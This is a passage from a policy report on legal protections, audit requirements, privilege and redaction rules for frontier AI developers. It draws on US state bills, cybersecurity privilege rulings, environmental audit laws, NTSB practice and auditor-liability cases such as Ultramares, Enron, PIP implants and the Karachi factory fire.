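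The bill doesn't require an outside audit. The protocol has to describe "whether and how" the developer will use third parties, so a developer could apparently write that it won't use any. The bill also sets no minimum standard for the protocol. In the earlier example, a developer promised special safeguards only if 45 of 50 amateurs completed a dangerous laboratory task with the model's help. That developer could keep its immunity as long as it followed its protocol and published its reports. It could also skip both documents for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

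A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It must involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. This threshold is strange because a developer could owe less for doing more harm. Suppose a careless developer's model helps someone make a weapon, and each victim could recover $3 million. The developer might owe $297 million if there were 99 victims, but would owe nothing if there were 100.

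OpenAI supported the bill, and Quartz (2026) quoted the company as favoring approaches that focus on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that several AI policy experts told *Wired* the measure was more extreme than bills OpenAI had backed before. The risk of being bankrupted by a lawsuit gives a developer a strong reason to be careful, although the bill's supporters could argue that this threat adds little in a true catastrophe, when damages would bankrupt any developer. The bill would also remove the threat of a lawsuit for harms at the lower end, which a large developer could afford to pay for.

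The bill went to a panel on AI and social media on February 18 and had not moved by April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). The law Illinois did enact requires an annual audit and gives companies no protection in return. OpenAI also publicly supported that law, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

### What protection does to a company's choices

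A simple calculation shows why the conditions for protection matter so much. Suppose an AI system could cause $100 million in harm. A safety measure costs $10 million and cuts the chance of that harm from 50% to 20%. The company's expected cost is

cost of the measure + chance of harm × chance that the victims win × $100 million

If victims win 80% of the time, the company expects to pay $40 million in damages without the measure. With it, the company expects to pay $26 million in total, $10 million for the measure and $16 million in damages, so it buys the measure.

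Now suppose an audited company gets a presumption that cuts the victims' chance of winning to 20%, and the auditor doesn't ask about the measure. The company expects to pay $10 million without the measure and $14 million with it, so it skips the measure. If the auditor refuses to certify a company without the measure, the company expects to pay $40 million without it and $14 million with it, so it again buys the measure.

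| Rule | Company's cost without the measure | Company's cost with the measure | What the company does | Average loss that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | $40 million | $26 million | Buys it | $4 million |
| Presumption, lax audit | $10 million | $14 million | Skips it | $40 million |
| Presumption, strict audit | $40 million | $14 million | Buys it | $16 million |

The more legal protection an audit gives a company, the stricter the audit has to be. While a lax audit with no legal effect wastes some money, one that creates a strong presumption in the company's favor makes the system more dangerous than it would have been without an audit.

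In the last column, the company would have bought the measure under ordinary negligence law anyway. So even with a strict audit, protection adds no safety and moves $12 million in expected costs from the company to the victims.

Legal protection for certified companies can help victims too when lawsuits are too weak to make a company careful. Suppose harm from AI is so hard to prove that victims win only 30% of the time. Without a certificate, the company expects to pay $15 million if it skips the measure and $16 million if it buys the measure, so it skips it. Now suppose a certificate requires the measure and cuts victims' chance of winning to 10%. The certified company expects to pay $12 million, so it buys the measure. Victims' average uncompensated loss falls from $35 million to $18 million, which leaves both sides better off even though victims win fewer cases.

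With these figures, protection helps only in a narrow range, when victims win between a fifth and a third of the time. If they win more often, ordinary law is already enough to make the company buy the measure. If they win less often, even complete immunity isn't worth $10 million to the company, and a legislature would need something else, such as a direct requirement with a fine.

Strict audit standards aren't enough either. Suppose the strict auditor overlooks a missing measure one time in four, and lets a rejected company install it and reapply. A company that first applies without the measure has a 25% chance of a $10 million cost and a 75% chance of a $14 million cost. The average is $13 million, less than the cost of installing the measure at the start. A $2 million penalty for each false application would remove the advantage.

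The model assumes that companies know these probabilities, which real companies don't. It also leaves out legal fees, lost customers and worries about reputation. Real victims often settle, and some never sue. The model also assumes that the measure doesn't affect who wins in court. In a negligence case it usually would, because a company that took a sensible precaution looks more careful, so ordinary law works better than the table suggests. But it works less well on a startup with $20 million, which can't pay $100 million in damages. Without the measure, the startup would expect to lose only $8 million. With it, the startup would have just $10 million left to pay damages, and its total expected cost would be $11.6 million, so the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't persuade it to buy the measure.

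### The case for protection

Supporters of protection point out that governments lack the staff and knowledge to write detailed rules for AI. In a 2023 paper, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" as an answer. The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that could achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licenses from those that failed.

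That design is mandatory, so the government doesn't need to reward companies with legal protection for joining. In 2025, the policy analyst Dean Ball suggested a voluntary version that would protect participating developers from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Developers would lose that protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could also revoke a private regulator's license for ignoring violations.

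A legislature that can't pass mandatory oversight might still pass a voluntary program, and a developer that joins lets outsiders examine far more before anyone gets hurt than a lawsuit would reveal. Private bodies can also revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a law. The Alliance for Secure AI made this argument for SB 813 in its letter to the Assembly committee, even though the bill no longer offered a liability shield.

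The other main benefit is certainty, because a clear standard lets a developer know how much care is enough. Without one, a developer that releases a model this year can't know what a jury will consider reasonable in 2029, especially after the jury has heard from someone the model hurt. Fear of that verdict can make a company take useful precautions, but it can also make the company have its model refuse every health question, which would hurt people who can't easily see a doctor.

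In its argument to the senators, Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, compared IVOs to private standards in accounting and green building and to the federal government's cybersecurity frameworks. These comparisons show that expert-written standards can be useful, but not that companies need a legal shield to adopt them. Green-building certification spread because owners and tenants valued it. In accounting, a federal appeals court upheld the fraud convictions of three auditors in 1969, although expert witnesses had testified that their work met professional standards. The court treated compliance as persuasive but not necessarily conclusive evidence, much as SB 813 now treats an AI audit.

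### The case against

When an audit misses a danger and someone gets hurt, the company usually pays if it was careless. Legal protection for audited companies shifts more of that cost to the injured person, who didn't choose the auditor and probably never heard of the audit. Customers might at least pay less for a product with limited liability, but a bystander injured in a cyberattack gets nothing in exchange.

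A liability shield also weakens the pressure on companies to go beyond the standard. If a private body had certified tugs in 1928 after checking their hulls and engines, and the certificate had carried immunity, the owner of the *T.J. Hooper* would have had less reason to buy a radio until the certifier required one. Under negligence law, a company must do what a careful company would do with current knowledge, but a certificate can reflect only what the certifier knew when it wrote the test. That may be a serious weakness in AI, where new ways around a safeguard appear within months.

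Lawsuits also produce information. Discovery can uncover a memo an auditor never saw, and publicity can warn other users. If a certificate ends cases early, those documents stay in the company's files, and the certifier may never learn what it missed.

A legislature can avoid some of these drawbacks. It can limit protection to the harms the auditor tested for, as Connecticut does. It can deny protection to a company that knew of a danger and hid it from the auditor, or that changed the model significantly after the audit. It can also make sure somebody else pays the victim, such as an insurer or a careless auditor. With all these conditions, a shield might be worth offering for a well-understood risk, where certifiers can show that companies using their standard cause less harm.

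Frontier AI doesn't yet have that kind of record, so treating an audit as evidence is the better rule for now. Under that rule, a thorough audit helps a company more than a thin one, because the user's lawyer can point out what the auditor skipped. Under a fixed presumption, both audits give the same benefit unless the statute sets a demanding standard for audits.

The supporters' claim that companies won't volunteer without a liability shield is uncertain. Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports without any promise of legal protection, but one company with an unusual interest in safety is weak evidence about the rest. Connecticut's pilot may provide a better test. The state's consumer protection department must evaluate it by the end of 2028, and the evaluation may cover how many companies took part. By then the program will have had only 15 months to approve IVOs, verify models and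 produce any results, so a low turnout could mean that companies wanted more protection or that the program had barely begun.

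## Secrecy: legal privilege, redaction and publication

A jury can judge an audit fairly only if it also sees what the auditor missed. In one version of the health chatbot example, the jury saw a clean two-page summary while the red team's report stayed in a law firm's file. Companies understandably want such files, but courts protect them from disclosure less often than companies hope.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

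A test that finds a danger also creates evidence that the company knew about it. After the chatbot's red team reported the problem, the company could no longer claim that nobody had foreseen it. The report could also increase the damages, because many states let juries award punitive damages against a company that knowingly ignored a danger.

A company that refuses to test can still be found negligent over risks it ought to have known about. But the injured user then has to prove what a test would have found, which is harder than showing the jury a real result.

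Suppose there is a 30% chance that a product has a serious fault. If the company does nothing, the fault would cost it an average of $8 million in damages. A $5 million repair would prevent three-quarters of the harm, leaving $2 million in damages. If opponents can get the test report, the report multiplies any remaining damages by 2.5, because it shows that the company knew about the fault.

| What the company does | Expected cost if opponents can get the report | Expected cost if the report stays secret |
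|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Tests and repairs | $3 million | $2.1 million |
| Tests and doesn't repair | $6 million | $2.4 million |

If the test is cheap, this company will run it, but only if the report stays secret. However, if the report raised the remaining damages by less than half, the company would save money by testing and repairing even without secrecy. A jury might also give the company credit for the repair. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how companies behave when opponents can read their tests.

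### When a test belongs to the lawyers

Two legal rules can keep a commissioned test secret. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice and can extend to an outside expert whom the lawyer needs to give that advice, such as a specialist who explains red-team transcripts. Work-product protection covers material prepared for a lawsuit that has begun or that the company reasonably expects. An opponent can sometimes overcome this protection by showing a substantial need for the material and no other practical way to get the equivalent.

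Both rules depend on why the company ran the test. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes how courts look beyond the contract and consider who hired, supervised and paid the experts, what the experts did, and who received their report. Many courts protect a communication only if its main purpose was legal advice.

Routine testing done before any harm occurs usually fails this legal test. After hackers broke into the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, the company tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014. The court called them "normal business functions" and ordered the company to hand them over, even though lawyers had supervised the work. The restaurant chain Arby's succeeded with a narrower claim. Its lawyers had hired a consultant solely to help them judge whether the company met a payment card security standard, and the court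 accepted that communications with the consultant were privileged.

The health chatbot's report looks more like Premera's audits, because a company that asks nurses to test an update is mainly trying to find out whether the update works. Work-product protection would also be hard to claim in March, before anyone had been injured. An AI developer might have a better argument than most companies, since eight states and some users have already sued OpenAI and a developer could reasonably expect more lawsuits. But it would still have to show that it wouldn't have run much the same test anyway.

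Even when privilege applies to a report, it doesn't protect the underlying facts, and a company can lose the privilege by showing the report to outsiders. Courts disagree about whether a company that gives a privileged report to a regulator can still withhold it from private plaintiffs.

A company also cannot use privilege selectively. If it cites its lawyers' red-team exercise as proof of care, a judge will usually make it disclose the exercise. The chatbot's company tried to avoid this by showing the jury only the auditor's summary. But the auditor had relied on the exercise to confirm that staff followed the testing procedure, so the user's lawyer could argue that fairness requires the company to produce the whole report.

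### The Capital One report

In 2019 someone gained access to the bank Capital One's data on about 100 million credit card customers and applicants in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020) describes the dispute that followed. The bank hired outside lawyers a day after confirming the breach. Four days later, the lawyers engaged Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate under their direction and report to them. When customers sued and asked for the report, the bank claimed work-product protection.

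The court asked whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant prepared the report, and whether the report would have existed in essentially the same form without one. Capital One satisfied the first part of the test but not the second, for three main reasons:

- The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same services. The new agreement mainly changed who directed the work and who received the report.
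- It first paid Mandiant from a budget for "business critical" expenses, and only later reclassified the cost as legal.
- The report reached about 50 employees outside the legal department, as well as the board, financial regulators and the bank's external auditor.

In June 2020 a district judge upheld the order to hand over the report. The bank had objected that the order would discourage companies from keeping an expert on call, or force them to hire outsiders who didn't know their systems. The judge answered in a footnote that companies could use different vendors, different scopes of work or separate teams. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that this is often harder in practice, because a firm that already knows the network can respond faster.

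One trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. National Law Review reported that the only issue before the district judge was work-product protection, so the decision doesn't settle how attorney-client privilege applies to such reports. Still, the same reasoning could cause trouble for an AI developer whose published safety framework promises a red-team test before each release. A court could treat that promise much like the bank's earlier contract, as evidence that the test would have happened with or without lawyers.

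The third reason creates a practical problem because engineers need to read a red-team report to repair the chatbot. Each additional person who uses the report for repairs makes it look less like legal advice.

### What lawyers did next

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods studied how such rules affect investigations of cyberattacks. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. At least two researchers attended each interview, and one took notes because people were uncomfortable with recordings. They later sent participants a summary of their findings and asked for corrections.

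None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". One lawyer commissioned written reports in about 75% of cases before the Capital One ruling, and in about 25% or fewer afterward.

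When investigators did write a report, lawyers edited it heavily. One told them to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Several wanted no written recommendations, because a company that received nine and followed three would look careless if one of the other six could have stopped a later attack.

This made repairs harder. Technical staff had no document to show managers when asking for money. Investigators complained that lawyers garbled their advice when passing it on, and one pointed out that nobody could read out 7,000 internet addresses for a client to block or allow. Lawyers were also less likely to request a report when the company's security had been especially poor.

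The researchers acknowledge that interviews can't show how common a practice is or prove what caused it. Some of the lawyers also had a business reason to emphasize secrecy, because it helped them keep control of investigations. But investigators and some lawyers described the same damage, which makes the account more convincing.

Schwarcz and colleagues found much less harm before an attack. Companies kept testing their systems even though opponents could usually obtain the results, and most interviewees thought the benefits of testing far outweighed the legal risk. The test reports were less candid, though. Lawyers softened alarming language, and one lawyer told a security firm to leave a terrible assessment in draft.

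A red-team test of an unreleased model is more like these routine checks than an investigation after a breach. The findings therefore suggest that most developers would keep testing without special protection, though they might write less frankly. The comparison is imperfect because a company that neglects its own network suffers directly from an attack, while a developer may lose little when a user follows bad medical advice from its model. Fear of lawsuits could thus have more influence on whether a developer tests.

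### When states made environmental audits secret

American states tried to solve this problem for pollution in the 1990s. Oregon passed the first environmental audit privilege law in 1993, and more than 20 states had a privilege or immunity law by the end of the decade. Privilege laws let a company withhold its voluntary audit report from courts and regulators. Immunity laws reduced or removed penalties for violations that the company disclosed and corrected. Most of these laws had exceptions for fraud, violations the company failed to fix, or information the law already required it to collect.

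The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws. It argued that privilege would hide evidence of serious violations from regulators and from people living near a plant, and would create disputes over what counted as an audit. It also doubted that companies needed the protection. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of the companies that conducted audits said one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them. The EPA had leverage because states needed its approval to run many federal environmental programs. Texas and several other states narrowed their laws.

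The EPA's alternative was to reduce penalties without making the audit secret. Under its current policy, from 2000, a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it discloses the violation within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes violations that caused serious actual harm and those found through monitoring that the law already required. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used the program to disclose actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities.

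Research gives more support to immunity for disclosed violations than to audit secrecy. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that privilege and immunity laws led companies to audit more. But *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations to the EPA in states that gave immunity for disclosed violations. Recent inspections and other enforcement also made disclosure more likely.

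Some companies may have disclosed violations strategically. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (2007), the economist Sarah Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities that disclosed violations were less likely to be inspected afterward, and that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose. A company could disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors away from a more serious one. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico found that the typical violation disclosed under the federal policy was relatively minor, and more likely to involve reporting than the violations the EPA found itself.

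These studies can't include violations that companies found but didn't disclose, so they can't rule out that privilege encouraged some useful private repairs. The number of disclosures is also poor evidence that a program makes people safer. An AI regulator that rewarded disclosures would need to check whether developers were reporting dangerous advice or only late paperwork.

### Publish the facts, keep the verdict out of court

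American aviation law lets people suing over an accident use the facts from the official investigation but not its conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air accidents and publishes its findings, including the probable cause. Federal law bars anyone from using the Board's own accident report in a lawsuit for damages. However, the parties can use the investigators' factual reports, and investigators can testify about what they observed, so the jury can hear what happened before deciding who should pay.

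This lets investigators speculate about causes and recommend changes without deciding a lawsuit, and other airlines can still learn from the accident. By contrast, the public may never see a privileged report.

After the chatbot user's heart attack, a similar AI investigator could publish the transcripts, the model version and the dates when the company learned of the danger. The user's lawyer could show the jury all of this, but not the investigator's opinion that the April release caused the injury.

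The aviation model depends on an investigator who can demand evidence and doesn't work for the company. The NTSB is a government agency that can issue subpoenas. A private auditor who sees only what the developer provides has no comparable power, so keeping that auditor's conclusions out of court would copy the NTSB's secrecy without the investigation that justifies it. The aviation rule also applies after an accident, so it offers little guidance on a test that finds a danger before a product's release.

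### Who reads the Illinois audit

Illinois's AI audit law gives the auditor much more information than anyone else outside the company. Under the General Assembly's text, each reader gets different information.

| Reader | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| The auditor | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published |
| The developer | The full audit report, which it must keep for as long as a frontier model is in use plus five years |
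| The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency | A redacted copy |
| The public | A high-level summary and a redacted copy, within 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| An injured person | No special right to the report, but the usual right to request evidence in a lawsuit |

The developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are not valid grounds. For example, the developer would struggle to justify redacting an auditor's finding that the head of safety has no power to delay a release.

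This arrangement is weak because the developer makes the redactions itself. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Even if the attorney general asks for access, the Act provides for a redacted version. The attorney general might get the full report through general investigative powers or a lawsuit over penalties, but would first need reason to suspect that the redactions hid a problem.

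The next year's auditor could compare the full and public versions of the previous report and call an unjustified redaction a violation, because the annual audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction rules. By then, however, the public would have relied on the misleading version for a year, and the developer could redact the new report too.

The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises, keep information confidential, and limit note-taking and copying. These rules can protect real secrets, but an auditor without adequate notes will find it harder to explain a disputed conclusion later. Cybersecurity investigators face a similar problem when lawyers tell them not to write a report.

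Illinois also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession, along with the auditor's working papers, from public-records requests. A journalist couldn't get the report by asking the state for it, but an injured person's lawyer could still demand it from the developer, because the exemption doesn't create a legal privilege. The developer would have a weak claim to work-product protection because, according to the law firm Traub Lieberman's summary of the Capital One ruling, that protection doesn't cover material a company prepares to meet regulatory requirements. A judge could protect real trade secrets by limiting who may read the report and how they may use it.

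The public will see even less about safety incidents. Developers' incident reports to the state are exempt from public-records requests, as are their summaries of the risks from using models internally. From 2029 the state must publish an annual report on incidents, but with anonymized and aggregated information, so readers might learn that three serious incidents occurred without learning that one developer had all three.

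### Anthropic's proposal for evaluators

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that someone outside the company should judge its redactions. The California Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes the proposal, which is part of a framework for regulating advanced AI. Developers would have to start regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's latest risk report without redactions, have access to its most capable models, and get reasonable answers to relevant questions.

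The evaluator would then publish a review of the risk report, covering the quality of the evidence and analysis, any disagreement with the main claims, and whether the redactions were appropriate and material. A redaction can be appropriate and still be material, as was perhaps true of the withheld examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

Evaluators would not be allowed to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters, or a model's architecture, cost or size. They would generally be free to publish anything else, including how the developer behaved during the review. For example, an evaluator could report that the developer delayed its answers for three weeks or refused to let the evaluator speak to the monitoring team.

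This would fix much of the problem with Illinois's redactions. The main uncertainty is who decides what counts as confidential. The terms the committee quotes give examples but don't specify who would settle a dispute, and a developer could describe an embarrassing test result as a "proprietary detail". Disclosing a redaction also has limited value, as METR's October work with Anthropic showed. A law could let the evaluator take a disputed redaction to a regulator, who would read the full text and decide within a short deadline.

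The proposal also does not reduce a developer's fear of lawsuits. An injured person's lawyer could use a critical review to work out which documents to request. That helps accountability, but it gives the developer a reason to write less in the risk report.

### Testing a middle design

A compromise would protect companies that deal with a danger and give nothing to those that hide it. It could have three rules:

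1. If a voluntary test finds a danger and the company reports it within 21 days and repairs it within 60, the regulator waives penalties. In a lawsuit, opponents can use the transcripts, dates and other facts, but not the testers' opinions and recommendations.
2. A company that conceals a danger gets no protection. It has to give the regulator the test results even if a law firm commissioned the test, although its lawyers' advice stays privileged. It also can't use a clean audit as evidence of care while withholding a related test.
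3. An audit that the law requires is never privileged.

The statute should state the third rule explicitly. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root could claim privilege over an internal investigation because legal advice was one of its significant purposes, even though federal rules required the company to have a compliance program. A developer might use that ruling to argue that a required audit is privileged because the company's lawyers directed it partly to give the company legal advice.

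The first rule has a flaw, as the health chatbot example shows. Suppose the red team reports the danger on March 15, and the company tells the regulator on March 20 and promises a repair by May 14. It still releases the update on April 1, and the user is injured on April 10. Because the company has met both deadlines, the jury never hears that the testers advised against release. The protection should therefore not cover harm that occurs while the company knowingly leaves people exposed to the danger.

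If the company instead delays the update until it repairs the chatbot, the protection makes more sense. Suppose the repaired chatbot still gives one user dangerous advice in June. The jury could see the test results from before and after the repair, but not a tester's comment that the company should have spent another month on the repair.

Keeping reports secret also can't make every useful test worthwhile for the company. In the earlier calculation, a company could save money by testing if its report stayed secret and the repair cost $5 million. If the repair cost $7 million, testing and repairing would cost an average of $2.7 million, compared with $2.4 million for not testing. A legislature that wants companies to look for expensive faults would have to require the tests.

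Developers could object that this protection is too uncertain, because a judge may decide three years after the testers write their report whether the company repaired the fault quickly enough. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court warned that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". The cybersecurity interviews support this objection, since lawyers responded to uncertainty by keeping findings out of writing. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by confirming in writing, within a few weeks, that it accepts the repair.

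Injured people complain that they would lose evidence to encourage tests that most companies probably run already. The testers' opinions can also be the clearest part of a report. A juror who reads 200 transcripts may not realize how dangerous the advice was until a nurse who tested the system explains that she begged the company not to release it.

The injured person's objection is more convincing for tests done before release. Schwarcz and colleagues likewise reject a new privilege for routine security tests, because they found little sign that companies avoid such tests and feared that a privilege would hide evidence of carelessness. They would protect only the response to an attack, and would require companies to disclose standardized evidence in return. Lawmakers could make the same distinction for AI. They could waive penalties for faults that a developer finds and repairs before release,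 but keep the test report available to injured people. After an accident, they could protect investigators' opinions but require the developer to preserve and disclose the facts.

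## When the auditor is wrong: liability and discipline of auditors

If an audit report's conclusion is wrong, the company that hired the auditor can sue for breach of contract, but it rarely has a reason to complain about a clean report. A regulator may be able to revoke the auditor's license, and a prosecutor can bring charges for fraud. Someone hurt by the company's product has a stronger reason to sue, but has no contract with the auditor, so they must first persuade a court that the auditor owed them a duty of care.

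### Lenders and investors who trusted the accounts

The classic American case began in 1924, when the accounting firm Touche, Niven & Co. certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, had a net worth of more than $1 million. Stern was actually insolvent and had hidden this partly by recording about $700,000 in fictitious sales. Touche knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to lenders and supplied 32 signed copies. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on it when lending to Stern and lost money when Stern went bankrupt in 1925.

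In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a lender's negligence claim against auditors. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless mistake could expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let the fraud claim go to trial, because a jury could find fraud if the auditors had certified the accounts without genuinely believing they were accurate. Many other states later let a lender sue for negligence if the auditor knew that a limited group would rely on the accounts for a particular kind of transaction.

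In the British case *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then taken it over. It claimed that the audited accounts had shown a profit of £1.3 million when Fidelity had made a loss. The House of Lords ruled that the auditor owed Caparo no duty, because the law required the audit to help shareholders as a group supervise the company, not to help investors choose shares. An AI auditor could similarly argue that its report exists to inform a regulator, so a legislature that wants the audit to protect the public should say so in the statute.

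Congress gave some investors much stronger rights in section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. People who buy newly issued securities can sue the auditor who certified the accounts in the offering document if those accounts contained a material misstatement. Buyers don't have to prove that the auditor was careless. To avoid liability, the auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts.

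In 1968 a federal court applied this rule to Peat Marwick, the auditor of BarChris, which built bowling alleys. Before BarChris sold bonds to the public, Peat Marwick sent an accountant to check whether anything important had changed since the audit. He was on his first job as a senior accountant and spent about 20 hours on the review. The court found that he had skipped steps in the firm's own written program and accepted management's answers too easily, so the firm's defense failed.

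Section 11 of the Securities Act largely solves Cardozo's problem of indeterminate liability by limiting claims to one document, the investors who bought securities under it and the price they paid. Investors who rely on other audited accounts usually have to prove that the auditor meant to deceive them or was reckless. After an AI disaster, no offering price would limit the damages, and anyone could be a victim.

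### People who are physically hurt

*Ultramares* and *Caparo* concerned financial losses, but courts are more willing to protect people from physical injury. American law can hold inspectors liable to strangers if they carelessly perform a task they took on to protect them. In 1964 the Illinois Supreme Court, applying Florida law, upheld a verdict against an insurer whose engineers had inspected a building site where a hoist later fell with 19 workers aboard. In 1969 a California court let a shopper who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. An English court let an injured passenger sue the inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly.

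The health chatbot's injured user would still have a weak case against the auditor. The auditor had agreed to check only whether a testing procedure existed and whether staff followed it, and its finding was correct. Even if the auditor had promised to test the chatbot's health answers and hadn't done so, the user would have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented the injury. The company released the update against its own red team's advice, so it might have ignored the auditor too.

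### Enron and the public oversight board

Enron, an American energy company that had hidden debts in a network of partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began to investigate, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks, with $72.5 million (1%) coming from Andersen's American firm.

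The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors under new supervision but gave investors no broad new right to sue them. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, sets standards, and can fine or bar firms and individuals. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Before the Act, accounting firms largely reviewed one another.

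The Act also banned auditors from selling many consulting services to audit clients, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. A committee of independent directors now hires the auditor and sets its pay, and the lead partner must leave the audit after five years. The company still pays for the audit, but the managers who prepared the accounts have less control over the auditor.

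The PCAOB publishes the failures it finds in individual audits but keeps its criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. This gives the firm a reason to fix it, although clients may not learn about a serious weakness in the meantime.

### Did inspections improve audits?

Some countries, including China, kept American inspectors out for years, so only some auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States were open to inspection. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux found that these auditors were more likely than the others to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the timing suggests that the inspections made auditors more willing to report bad news.

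Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017) found a similar effect within the United States. After inspectors criticized more of an audit firm's internal control audits, the firm issued more adverse opinions on controls, including at clients whose accounts later proved wrong. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is weaker evidence that audits improved, since investors can be wrong.

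In 2024, inspectors still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% the year before. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. An auditor can reach the right conclusion without enough evidence, so a failure of this kind doesn't necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

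Audit firms can also try to cheat their inspectors. Current and former PCAOB employees helped KPMG staff obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and KPMG staff used the lists to review those files in advance. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG $50 million in 2019, partly for this. An AI regulator would also need to keep its list of planned checks confidential.

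### The certified breast implants

European law required Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, to have an approved certifier check its breast implants before it could sell them. The German company TÜV Rheinland was its certifier from 1997. PIP's paperwork described an approved medical silicone, but the company filled many implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that staff hid the evidence before TÜV's visits.

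TÜV reviewed the product design and PIP's quality system. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined business records or had the implants tested. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. French inspectors found the industrial gel in March 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. Because PIP went bankrupt, many of these women sued TÜV.

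Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sought €40,000. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But a certifier with evidence of a possible fault had to take all necessary steps to investigate. The court accepted that certification was meant to protect patients, but left the question of when they could sue to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June.

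In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay an interim €3,000 to each of more than 1,600 women. An appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay a further €60 million in interim compensation to about 20,000 women. Appeals courts in Aix-en-Provence and Paris found TÜV negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light. TÜV maintained that PIP had deceived it too. Women who won still had to wait for an individual medical assessment to determine their final amount.

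### The certified factory in Karachi

On September 11, 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. Three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers health and safety, child labor, wages and working hours. RINA had left the inspection to a local firm.

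Workers couldn't escape because exits were locked and windows had bars. The building lacked a working alarm, and its wooden upper floor burned easily. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire after an extortion demand, so the certifier could say that it couldn't have predicted the cause. But usable exits can save people however a fire starts, and an inspector can check for them.

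The German retailer KiK, the factory's main customer, paid $1 million in emergency relief and agreed in 2016 to pay another $5.15 million to survivors and families. Four of them also sued KiK in Germany, but the court ruled in 2019 that they had waited too long under Pakistani law. RINA, which had certified the factory, denied responsibility. Mediation under international guidelines for businesses produced a draft agreement for RINA to pay $400,000, but RINA declined to sign, and the victims apparently received nothing from it.

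### What AI laws provide
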